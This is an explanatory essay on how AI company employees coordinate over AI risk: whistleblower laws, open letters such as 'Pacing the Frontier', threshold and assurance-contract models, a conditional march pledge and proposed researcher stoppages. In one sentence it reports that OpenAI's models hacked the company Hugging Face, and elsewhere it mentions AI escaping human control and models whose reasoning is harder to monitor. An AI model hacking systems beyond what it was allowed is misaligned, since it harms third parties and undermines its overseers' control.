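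According to The Decoder, OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee that included Altman. The letter called for a channel that also reached people outside the company. OpenAI later published its whistleblowing policy, and in the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that no other company in its index had published one in full.

### From company promises to law

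Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reported in July that OpenAI whistleblowers had also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about the agreements. On August 1 the Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman, citing both the complaint and the "Right to Warn" letter, and asked for copies of any revised agreements. Grassley had been fighting restrictive secrecy agreements for over a decade, so the OpenAI staff mostly gave him a new case rather than changing his mind.

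California acted before Congress did. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025 after long negotiations. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to use contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection is narrower than the letter demanded. It covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, and only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, not to the press.

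Grassley introduced a federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, and it addresses the letter's complaint about legal but dangerous conduct. Staff could report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, as well as breaches of federal law, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026), someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay.

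In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) think the bill is mostly sound but could exclude evaluators who test frontier models under contract and employees who report violations of state AI laws. An employee who saw a company break California's SB 53 might therefore have to rely on that state's protections alone. Those protections could also change. One sponsor's office says a separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

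Twenty-two groups have backed Grassley's bill, his office says, but the Senate committee responsible for it had taken no action by June 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in early November. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the incoming Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier AI, but is unsure what a divided government can pass.

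## Letters signed by AI company employees

Only thirteen people signed the "Right to Warn" letter, but in 2026 employees of competing AI companies published two letters with far more signatures. In February nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their employers to refuse two military uses of AI. In July more than a thousand people signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. Neither letter committed its signatories to strike, resign or do anything else, so any influence the letters had came from showing people who else agreed.

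### Why a list of names can matter

Michael Chwe, who studies how people coordinate, describes in *Rational Ritual* (2001) two colleagues riding home some distance apart on a packed bus. A friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to both of them to get off for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. Both hear the shout, but they may both stay on the bus because neither knows whether the other heard. If they had made eye contact at that moment, the invitation would have been common knowledge and they could both have got off.

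An employee who is worried about an AI company's plans may learn from private conversations that many colleagues are worried too, but not what those colleagues think everyone else believes. A published letter solves this problem because everyone can read the same names and knows that the others can too. Chwe found that companies selling products that people prefer to buy when others do, such as computers, paid more per viewer to advertise on the most popular television programmes, which suggests that advertisers value this kind of publicity.

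People differ in how many others must act before they will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter called this number a person's threshold, and his *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) showed how much can depend on these differences. Suppose ten employees are deciding whether to sign a letter, and each can see how many have already signed.

| Thresholds of the ten employees | Signatures |
|---|---|
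| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

In the first group, the person with a threshold of 0 signs without waiting for anyone. That signature is enough for the person with a threshold of 1, the two signatures together are enough for the next person, and so on until all ten have signed. The second group differs only in that one person's threshold is 2 instead of 1. The first person signs, but everyone else needs at least two signatures, so the letter fails. The average threshold is only slightly higher in the second group, 4.6 instead of 4.5, but an outsider would probably conclude that nearly everyone in it was against the letter.

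Organisers can get past a gap like this by finding one more early signatory. If they persuade either of the people with a threshold of 2 to sign, the other follows, and then the remaining seven. Letting people sign anonymously can lower thresholds because it reduces the risk. Organisers can also collect signatures privately and publish them together, so that nobody's name appears alone. Or they can promise to publish nothing until enough people have signed, which makes the letter a kind of conditional pledge.

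Employees deciding whether to sign a letter care who has signed as well as how many. A company's chief scientist may persuade more people than fifty strangers would, and alarming news can quickly lower the number of signatures everyone needs to see before signing.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The February letter grew out of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted no such restrictions. According to the letter, the Pentagon was trying to get Google and OpenAI to agree to what Anthropic had refused, and had considered using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The act is a Cold War law that gives the government powers over private industry.

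The signatories asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing permission for both uses. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes their description of the Pentagon as trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". They wrote that this could work only if the companies' employees did not know where the others stood, so they thought a letter could help.

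If the companies were in an assurance game, where each would rather refuse a contract if the other did too, evidence that OpenAI's staff would resist it should make Google more willing to refuse, and vice versa. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each would rather accept regardless of what the other did, the letter could have worked only by making acceptance less attractive, for example because executives feared that researchers would leave.

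The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, checked that signatories worked at the two companies but let them hide their names from the public. Somebody who signs anonymously risks little, so their signature gives managers less reason to think they would quit over the issue.

The letter had just over 200 signatures on the evening of Thursday, February 26. The next day it had more than 330, according to *AI For Us, Not Against Us* (2026), a public petition supporting the letter. On Saturday, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) counted 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI. The total was close to a thousand by the time TechRadar published *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Granovetter's model would predict such fast public growth if early signatures encouraged later ones, but news coverage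 could also have caused it by telling more people about the letter.

The signatories were a small share of each company's workforce. Google's parent, Alphabet, employed nearly 200,000 people, so Saturday's 573 signatures came from about 0.3% of them. OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees, so its 93 signatures came from roughly 1%. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google responded by letting the contract expire and publishing principles that limited military uses of its AI, but it dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

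The Pentagon held its position in 2026 and designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. TechRadar reported that OpenAI and Google were negotiating over the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI reached a deal with the Defense Department before Sam Altman visited Congress in March, according to Hoodline's *Sam Altman Blitzes D.C. as Trump World Scrambles Over New AI Rules* (2026).

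Altman said that OpenAI's deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, which sounds close to what the signatories wanted. But the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for insisting on similar limits, so it probably found OpenAI's easier to accept. The letter may have given OpenAI's negotiators a reason to ask for any limits at all. The signatories had also asked for a united front, but OpenAI settled separately while Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon continued.

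### Collecting names for Pacing the Frontier

The organisers of Pacing the Frontier gathered most of their signatures before publishing anything. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic passed the petition around and shared it with people at Google DeepMind. Bloomberg found out and published a story while it was still unclear how many people would sign. Business Report's *AI's race to the future faces a new question* summarises that story.

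The leak could have hurt the campaign. Organisers can quietly drop a private petition that attracts few signatures, but once Bloomberg had reported that this one was going around, a short list would have shown the whole industry that most people had declined to sign. But the statement had 1,134 signatures from nearly a dozen companies when it came out on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. By August 2 it had 1,324 (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The February letter's signature count had more than tripled in two days, while this statement's grew by only 17% in five, because the organisers had collected so many names before publishing it.

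A copy of the list from launch day shows that 867 signatories of Pacing the Frontier gave a name and 267, or 24%, did not. The last column below gives estimates made that evening by Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, who used slightly later counts and staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures at launch | Share of signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
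| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Not estimated |
| Others | 18 | 2% | Not estimated |

Google's 1.9% is too high, because Trask divided its signatures by about 10,000 people, a small part of Alphabet's workforce, though at least one signatory worked in Google's cloud business. The percentages also don't reflect how senior the signatories were. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and noted that xAI, now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

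A missing signature does not prove that someone disagreed. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) is a blog post by a strong supporter who was on vacation while the petition was circulating. xAI's absence matters more, because a company deciding whether to slow down needs to know about the rival least likely to join it. The letter showed only that xAI's staff had not signed in any visible numbers.

### When employers agree with their staff

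The employees who signed in February were pressing their own companies. The July petition was aimed at the US government, and two of the companies supported its demand. Anthropic endorsed the petition the day it came out. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment.

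OpenAI also contributed to the text. "We helped participate in the language on that," Altman told reporters the day after publication, according to SmarterX. It is not clear how formal this help was. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter, but they may have done so in their own time rather than on the company's behalf. The result still suited OpenAI. Altman wanted the tools for pacing AI, and decisions about using them, to belong to the government rather than to any one company. The petition asked the government to support the tools and made no requests of the companies.

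Support from company leaders must have made signing safer for many people at OpenAI and Anthropic. But Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI risk, so its staff might have signed in large numbers even if Amodei had not. Meta's employees had no such support. The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg criticised rival companies' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day that Meta's chief scientist signed. The 62 people at Meta who signed were taking a bigger risk than most of the 533 at Anthropic, so their signatures are better evidence of conviction.

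Even well-informed people learned something new from the letter. Mowshowitz became more hopeful partly because he saw that such a letter was possible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI without signing its exit agreement, raised his estimates of the chance of good outcomes, largely in response to the news. If people who follow the companies closely had underestimated the support for pacing, many employees probably had too.

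### Stronger words or more names

The statement asked for the ability to slow AI development later if necessary. It did not ask anyone to slow down now, and it did not mention extinction. Mowshowitz, who would have gone further, called the letter masterfully worded because of these choices. People could sign even if they thought a slowdown premature or doubted that AI might kill everyone. The word "pace" also helped, because many people already objected to "pause" and "shutdown". Mowshowitz believed the organisers could not have said more without losing signatures or important names.

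Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, went through the text clause by clause and thought it still played down the danger. Soares most harshly criticised the phrase "To realize AI's potential" for treating AI as a good thing that needs only a little extra care. Soares also objected to the opening, which said that a dramatically better future was "not guaranteed". According to Soares, experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would accept a statement that the bridge might improve commutes but was not guaranteed to.

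Soares also complained that "emerging risks" was ambiguous. A politician might think of models breaking into another company's computers, while the person signing meant AI systems that escape human control and wipe out humanity. "Security measures" and "oversight" made the problem sound manageable by ordinary means, but Soares did not think they could contain a self-improving superintelligence. Soares would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

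Mowshowitz preferred that sentence but thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures. Mowshowitz believed the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because security and oversight would help even if they were not enough, and people could argue about what else was needed once the government had started.

Granovetter's model strengthens this defence. In the example of ten employees, a word that makes one person slightly more cautious reduces the signatures from ten to one. Stronger wording can therefore lose many more people than object to it. Organisers cannot know everyone's threshold in advance, so they have reason to be careful with each word.

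But the model includes only the number of signatures, and Soares's complaint is about what readers can learn from them. The signatories of Pacing the Frontier disagree widely. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that Drake Thomas of Anthropic puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%. Dean Ball of OpenAI has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis.

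The letter made it common knowledge that its signatories want to prepare. It did not show how many would support slowing down, or in what circumstances, which is what a rival company would most want to know. The organisers partly addressed this by publishing personal comments beside the names. Leo Gao of OpenAI could write that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" without asking a thousand colleagues to agree. This avoids some of a petition's usual compromise, since the shared text can stay mild while individuals say what they think. However, only 70 of the 1,134 signatories had left a comment at launch, a small and self-selected sample.

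The letter was mildly worded, but it was soon presented as a stronger demand. Gold's report for CNN began by saying that top staff had urged the government to slow AI development, which is more than they had asked for. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button", and demanded that the companies pause at once. Soares had worried that the public would miss the alarm, but these accounts conveyed it. They also gave the impression that the signatories supported a pause, when some had signed because the letter did not call for one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

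The signatories of the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, declared in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They made no demand of anyone, unlike the signatories of Pacing the Frontier, who did not mention extinction.

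The 2023 sentence was also easy to repeat. *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track*, a post on LessWrong, praises it for letting ordinary people quickly grasp and pass on the fact that many experts take extinction seriously. The statement came two months after the open letter calling for a pause, which had asked for much more. Amodei signed both the 2023 statement and the 2026 one, so at least one chief executive was willing to sign each half of the message. That does not show that a thousand employees would have signed both halves together.

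### Did the letter serve the companies?

Critics of Pacing the Frontier suspected the leading companies of trying to protect their position. A system for slowing AI development could hold back competitors while today's leaders were ahead, and complicated rules are usually easier for large companies to follow. The timing gave their suspicion some support. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had just caught up with the best American ones. Four days before the petition appeared, Microsoft and other companies had published a letter defending such open models. OpenAI later signed that letter, but Anthropic did not.

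Robert O'Callahan, a Google software engineer who signed the petition, replied that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) suspected that critics looked for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if people in the industry really were this worried. He is well placed to judge the people he knows, but an employee who owns shares in Anthropic can honestly fear a catastrophe and still favour rules that happen to help Anthropic. Whether the tools would protect the leaders depends on their design, which the petition left open.

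The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky complained, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories had already addressed this in their statement, which said that no company could easily slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* accepted that reasoning. If it is right, asking Washington for help makes sense, since a government might be able to verify and enforce a slowdown.

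The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagreed that the companies were trapped. He argued that the situation had become so dangerous that continuing was irrational even for a company acting alone, and that if one company stopped, it would be easier for others to stop. The companies could also do plenty short of stopping. John Schulman, who signed the petition, wanted them to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted more openness about how companies train their most advanced models and use them internally. The petition could have included either request without requiring any company to fall behind, so Sinofsky was right that it let the companies off lightly.

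The letter's success was also harder to judge because its target was the government. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in November 2023. The reader expected this one to achieve little because the administration disliked international controls. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, thought such letters very useful because policymakers know they cannot tell which warnings matter, and a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

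Both readers may be right. OpenAI's managers could not have run the company without its staff, but the government does not depend on the signatories in that way, so they could offer it little besides information and political cover. By September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had turned back to the companies, calling on them to agree on a pacing framework among themselves in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

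## Pledges that bind only if enough others join

The people who signed Pacing the Frontier did not promise to do anything. Campaigners who want a promise can make it easier to give by having it bind only if a stated number of other people make it too. Economists call this an assurance contract. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter uses one, charging a project's backers only if the project reaches its target. AI campaigners have used the idea for a march on Washington, and one of them has proposed using it to get researchers at rival companies to stop work at the same time.

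### What a pledge protects against

Suppose going to a march in Washington would cost someone $300 in fares and lost time. A march of 100,000 people would be worth $500 to this person because it might make AI safer, and a smaller one would be worth nothing. The table shows how much the person gains or loses, depending on how many others take part.

| | Fewer than 99,999 others | Exactly 99,999 others | 100,000 or more others |
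|---|---|---|---|
| Goes without a pledge | −$300 | $200 | $200 |
| Pledges | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| Stays at home | $0 | $0 | $500 |

Someone who buys a ticket without knowing who else is coming loses $300 if the crowd is small, so staying at home looks better unless a huge crowd is at least 60% likely. A pledge removes that risk because, if too few people sign, the organisers don't call the march and nobody buys a ticket. If enough sign, everyone who pledged pays $300 for a march worth $500 to them.

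The pledge still leaves an incentive to free-ride, as the last column shows. Once 100,000 others have signed, the march will happen anyway, so somebody who cares only about these sums does best by staying at home. Signing leaves that person better off only when exactly 99,999 others have signed. So a selfish person should pledge only if, given that the march goes ahead with them, the chance that it would have failed without them is more than 60%, and for one person among 100,000 that chance is close to zero.

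Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town that must build a dike to hold back a flood. Suppose everyone in the town would refuse to free ride, but nobody knows that the others feel the same way. They all stay at home for fear of wasting effort on a dike that will never be finished, and the town floods. If the mayor promises to start work only when enough people have gathered, these townspeople will build the dike. A town full of free riders will still flood, even with this promise. The people most likely to sign up for an AI march are probably like the townspeople who refuse to free ride, so a pledge can bring them together, but it will do little to persuade people who are unwilling to march.

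The mayor could instead refuse to start unless everybody agrees to help. Nobody could then free ride, because a single refusal would stop the work. But if two people refuse, neither can get the dike built just by changing their own mind. For a town of 25 people, Tabarrok counts over 33 million equilibria, and the dike gets built in only one of them.

### Refunds and bonuses

People who give money can also choose how much. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, considered neighbours who want a streetlight. With their numbers scaled up, the light costs $100 and is worth $60 to each of two neighbours. A collector takes contributions and refunds them if they fall short. If both neighbours offer nothing, neither has reason to change, because neither would pay $100 alone. But neither would sensibly offer more than $60, so an offer below $40 can never get the light built. If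 both neighbours rule out such offers, they end up giving exactly $100 between them.

Bagnoli and Lipman proved that this works for any number of people, as long as the light is worth more to them in total than it costs. Free riding disappears because the contributions add up to exactly the price, so anyone who holds back a dollar loses the light.

The proof assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, and that the choice is between one light and none. Suppose the neighbours could buy two lights for $230 or one for $100, and both value the first at $100 and the second at $70. They should buy two, since the second adds $140 of value for $130. But whoever pays more can cut their contribution by $100, still get one light, and lose only $70 of value. Bagnoli and Lipman suggest raising the money in rounds, one light at a time.

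A march becomes more impressive gradually as more people join, so 95,000 people in Washington would be nearly as impressive as 100,000. Only the organisers' rule that the march needs 100,000 pledges makes it all or nothing, and supporters might reasonably doubt that anyone would cancel it with 95,000.

Tabarrok proposed a "dominant assurance contract", which pays the people who signed if too few others do. Someone who expects the plan to fail therefore has a reason to sign. If the contract needs everyone, signing is the best choice whatever the others do, because it brings either the payment or a public good worth more than its price. If it needs only some of the group, the rest can still free ride.

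In the simplest version, the contract always succeeds and the organiser never pays. It can fail when the organiser doesn't know how much each person values the good. In one of Tabarrok's examples, where people's valuations vary widely, it succeeds about half the time. In another, with 100 people whose valuations are similar, it succeeds more than 99% of the time.

Tabarrok later tested such payments in the laboratory with the economists Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas, comparing ordinary refunds with refunds plus a bonus for people whose project missed its target. The bonus could raise the success rate by half or more, so refunds alone had failed at least a third of the time in those comparisons. Bonuses paid only to early contributors worked as well as bonuses for all contributors.

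The bonus would be hard to use for a march. Contributors in an experiment hand over money, but people who pledge to march give only an email address, so an offer of $20 if the march did not go ahead would attract people with no intention of going. The organisers would owe almost $2 million if sign-ups stopped just short of 100,000.

### The march on Washington

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is collecting pledges for a march to demand an international treaty banning the development of superintelligence. The sign-up page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, is on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The page says that a large march can be very powerful but a small one "can send the wrong message". If 100,000 people pledge, MIRI will set a date, normally with at least a month's notice. Otherwise, it will put its efforts into other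 strategies.

MIRI tells supporters that the condition means "you can be sure your presence will count". They can be sure the crowd will be large, but one person's presence makes less difference alongside 100,000 others than it would in a small crowd.

The page's designer, who writes as Raemon, asked for sign-ups in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, a forum post from early 2026, when 711 people had pledged. By May 31, the date of the latest recorded count, 1,056 people had pledged and another 1,896 had signed up only to hear about marches. The pledges amounted to about 1% of the campaign's target, which would take decades to reach at that pace. The total has probably risen since, because a summer of alarming news about AI followed and the blogger Scott Alexander urged readers to sign in September, in *Open Thread 451* (2026).

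Even 100,000 pledges would not guarantee 100,000 marchers. One reader objected that, with a month's notice, they would be free on fewer than half of all possible days. Raemon expected most signers to mean only that they would make a good-faith effort to come.

By contrast, the organisation Irreplaceable announced in *National Walkout to Freeze AI* a walkout that would go ahead on October 20, 2026, however many people signed up. People could plan around the date, but they had to decide whether to join without any assurance of how many others would. Irreplaceable offered a different reassurance by listing partner organisations that have their own members, including National Nurses United and the Sunrise Movement.

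### One huge march or a growing series

Readers of Raemon's post asked why the threshold wasn't 10,000. Raemon replied that a march of that size would do approximately nothing. One reader completely disagreed, saying that it would get into the news and encourage supporters, so the next might draw 15,000 and the one after that 20,000. The reader cited Moscow in 2011, where the first big rally against electoral fraud drew 50,000 to 100,000 people and the second drew 100,000 to 200,000, because people had seen that it was safe to go.

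Raemon pointed out that the Moscow rallies had started on a much larger scale, but withdrew the claim that 10,000 people would achieve nothing and argued instead that a march of 10,000 might take about as much work as one of 100,000. A huge march would also need help from famous people, whom Raemon did not want to ask twice. Supporters would tire of repeated requests, and a permanent protest could drift into general hostility to technology, which politicians would find easier to dismiss. A pledge would let organisers put off most of the work until they knew that people would come.

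Another reader doubted that small protests do any harm, citing Greta Thunberg's school strike for the climate, which began with one 15-year-old. The reader admitted that choosing a famous protest biased the example, but argued that if the strike had failed, hardly anyone would have heard of it, so it could not have sent the wrong message.

The marches so far give some support to the series. PauseAI's London marches more than tripled in size between February and November 2026, to roughly 1,000 people, though Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* put the November march only in the hundreds. If the higher figure is right and growth continued at the same rate, the marches would reach 100,000 people in just under three years. Two marches are a weak basis for a forecast, and the early growth may have come from people who already agreed. In San Francisco, Futurism's *Protestors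 Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reported nearly 200 people at a Stop the AI Race march in March 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026) put the number in July in the hundreds.

Marches also reach people who would never visit a sign-up page. In *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, a participant compared the onlookers to an audience that likes the music but hasn't started dancing. Organisers can hand them a leaflet or invite them to the next march.

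The two plans compete less than the argument implied, because keeping a sign-up page open costs almost nothing and people who join small marches can also pledge to attend a huge one. They compete mainly for organisers' time and favours from celebrities. One reader proposed a compromise, with lower thresholds for individual cities and another for the number of cities taking part. This resembles Bagnoli and Lipman's remedy of paying for one streetlight at a time. It would also give campaigners something to celebrate before they reached 100,000. A threshold of 500 in London would probably have been met already.

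### Does a low count put people off?

Raemon wanted to pass 1,000 pledges because that seemed the minimum at which a visitor might think the march could happen. Fewer pledges might make people give up on the march, which would keep the number low.

In the table, a low count should not matter, because people who pledge lose nothing if the march never happens. But signing takes a minute and means handing over an email address. Someone who would pay $1 to avoid that, and would gain $200 from marching, should sign only if the chance of reaching the threshold is above 0.5%. A visitor who sees 1,056 pledges out of 100,000 could easily think the chance is lower. Tabarrok likewise argues that even a small inconvenience makes pessimism self-fulfilling, using the example of townspeople who have to walk to the town hall to sign up.

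A public pledge counter can also give the impression that few people care, which MIRI wanted to avoid. A politician who would conclude this from a march of 1,000 can draw the same conclusion from 1,056 pledges.

MIRI could have hidden its counter until it reached, say, 10,000, much as the organisers of Pacing the Frontier held back their list. But supporters would have had to trust that the campaign was making progress, and some would have suspected it wasn't. A visible counter makes more sense once the number is large enough to impress, or if the first target is small enough to look achievable.

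### Researchers who stop work together

AI researchers could slow development directly by refusing to work on it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026), a forum post from May, suggests that they pledge together to refuse. Its model is a moratorium in synthetic biology, where the researchers who had pioneered work on "mirror life" agreed to halt it because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

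Each researcher would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier company made the same promise. The proposal leaves both numbers open. The companies would be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. To keep the promise, researchers could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research.

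Organisers would first survey employees about what version of the pledge they might accept. They would then build a secure website where researchers signed with their real names and proved where they worked. The site would publish a running total for each company without naming the company, and would reveal the researchers' names only if the condition was met. Pledgers could see when a stoppage was getting close and make plans.

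Requiring *N* people at every company addresses each researcher's fear that rivals will race ahead, but it also lets the least willing company block the stoppage. If *N* were 50 and everyone who signed Pacing the Frontier at its launch had made this pledge, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would all have passed the threshold. The stoppage would still not have started, because only 18 signatures came from all other companies combined, with no visible support at xAI. Signing that petition also did not put anyone's salary at risk, whereas joining a stoppage could.

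Organisers could leave out xAI and the Chinese companies, but then those companies could catch up during the stoppage. The one reader who replied to the proposal estimated that the companies they trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI to join. The reader added that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would slow it less. The proposer answered that people generally thought companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that a walkout might soon be unable to make a major difference.

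### What happens after the threshold

Researchers who pledge to walk out if enough others join could lose their jobs, whereas marchers who make a similar pledge risk a few hundred dollars. The condition should make firing researchers harder because nobody walks out alone, but it doesn't replace wages lost during the stoppage. Foreign researchers have even more to lose. Those in the United States on an H-1B visa have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their job. Researchers at Chinese companies could also face pressure from their government.

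The danger therefore grows as the number of signatures rises. Signing carries little risk while the stoppage looks remote, but the last few signatures would start it. The proposal would let people withdraw if their circumstances changed, and some might use this as an excuse to back out when their company was two names short. Paying pledgers if the plan failed, as in Tabarrok's contract, would not help much here, because they would suffer most if it succeeded. A strike fund and free legal advice would help them more.

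Secrecy would protect pledgers only until the threshold was reached, and even then it would depend on the website. The organisers would have to confirm that each pledger worked at a particular company without letting the company find out. The proposer had no real solution and thought there was no risk-free way to check a work email address. A leak would expose pledgers to their employers before enough others had joined to protect them.

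The proposal says that a pledge would be useful even if too few people signed for it to take effect. A large number of signatures would still show that many researchers were willing to make a sacrifice to slow AI down, and a small number would show that governments could not leave the problem to the industry. But executives could cite the same small number as evidence that their staff were not very worried, so campaigners should not count on a failed pledge to help them.

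By September 2026, AI company employees had begun to organise across rival companies. After Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, workers at several companies met in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Some had joined a new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Such a group could lead a conditional pledge, which the person behind the May proposal was not able to do.

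In November, Alexander's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (2026) argued for going further. American labour law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a formal union. They can also strike over AI risks unrelated to their working conditions, but then the company may fire them. To stay protected, they could choose demands that count as working conditions, such as protection for whistleblowers or limits on automating their own jobs. Even in a protected strike, the company can hire replacements and keep them afterwards. Alexander thought that top researchers were too scarce for companies to risk this, but also reported that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October for leaking, an accusation that now seems to be false.

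Alexander's example of a joint strike is much narrower than a halt to all work on more capable AI. OpenAI's staff might object to building a "looped transformer", a type of model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and be told that Anthropic will otherwise build one first. They could then ask Anthropic's staff to promise to strike if Anthropic tried to build one. If the staff of both companies made this promise, neither company would need to fear that the other would go first. Alexander admits that such a deal might be only borderline legal, and that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the model. But the deal would need the support of staff at only two companies, and they would be well placed to notice if either company broke it.

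## The demand that companies pause if their rivals do

Protesters have asked the chief executives of AI companies to promise to stop building more powerful models if their main rivals verifiably stop too. This call for a conditional pause replaced an earlier, simpler demand that every company stop. Staff at two companies could bind their employers to a similar bargain by promising to strike together.

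### From "stop" to "stop if the others do"

The simpler demand came in March 2023, in the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 30,000 signatories asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts would draw up shared safety rules.

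No company paused. A year later, the institute published *The Pause Letter*, in which Aguirre (2024) wrote that "if anything they have sped up." Aguirre welcomed that year's new regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, and concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety.

The signatories had addressed all the companies at once, so each could ignore them without saying what it would do if the others agreed. Some might have refused even if the others had agreed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

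Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on September 1, 2025. According to The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he demanded that the company stop endangering lives and use its resources to halt the global AI race, and that Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. To meet the first demand, Anthropic would have had to stop developing AI while OpenAI and Google continued. The company had not responded publicly two weeks into the strike, which lasted 30 days.

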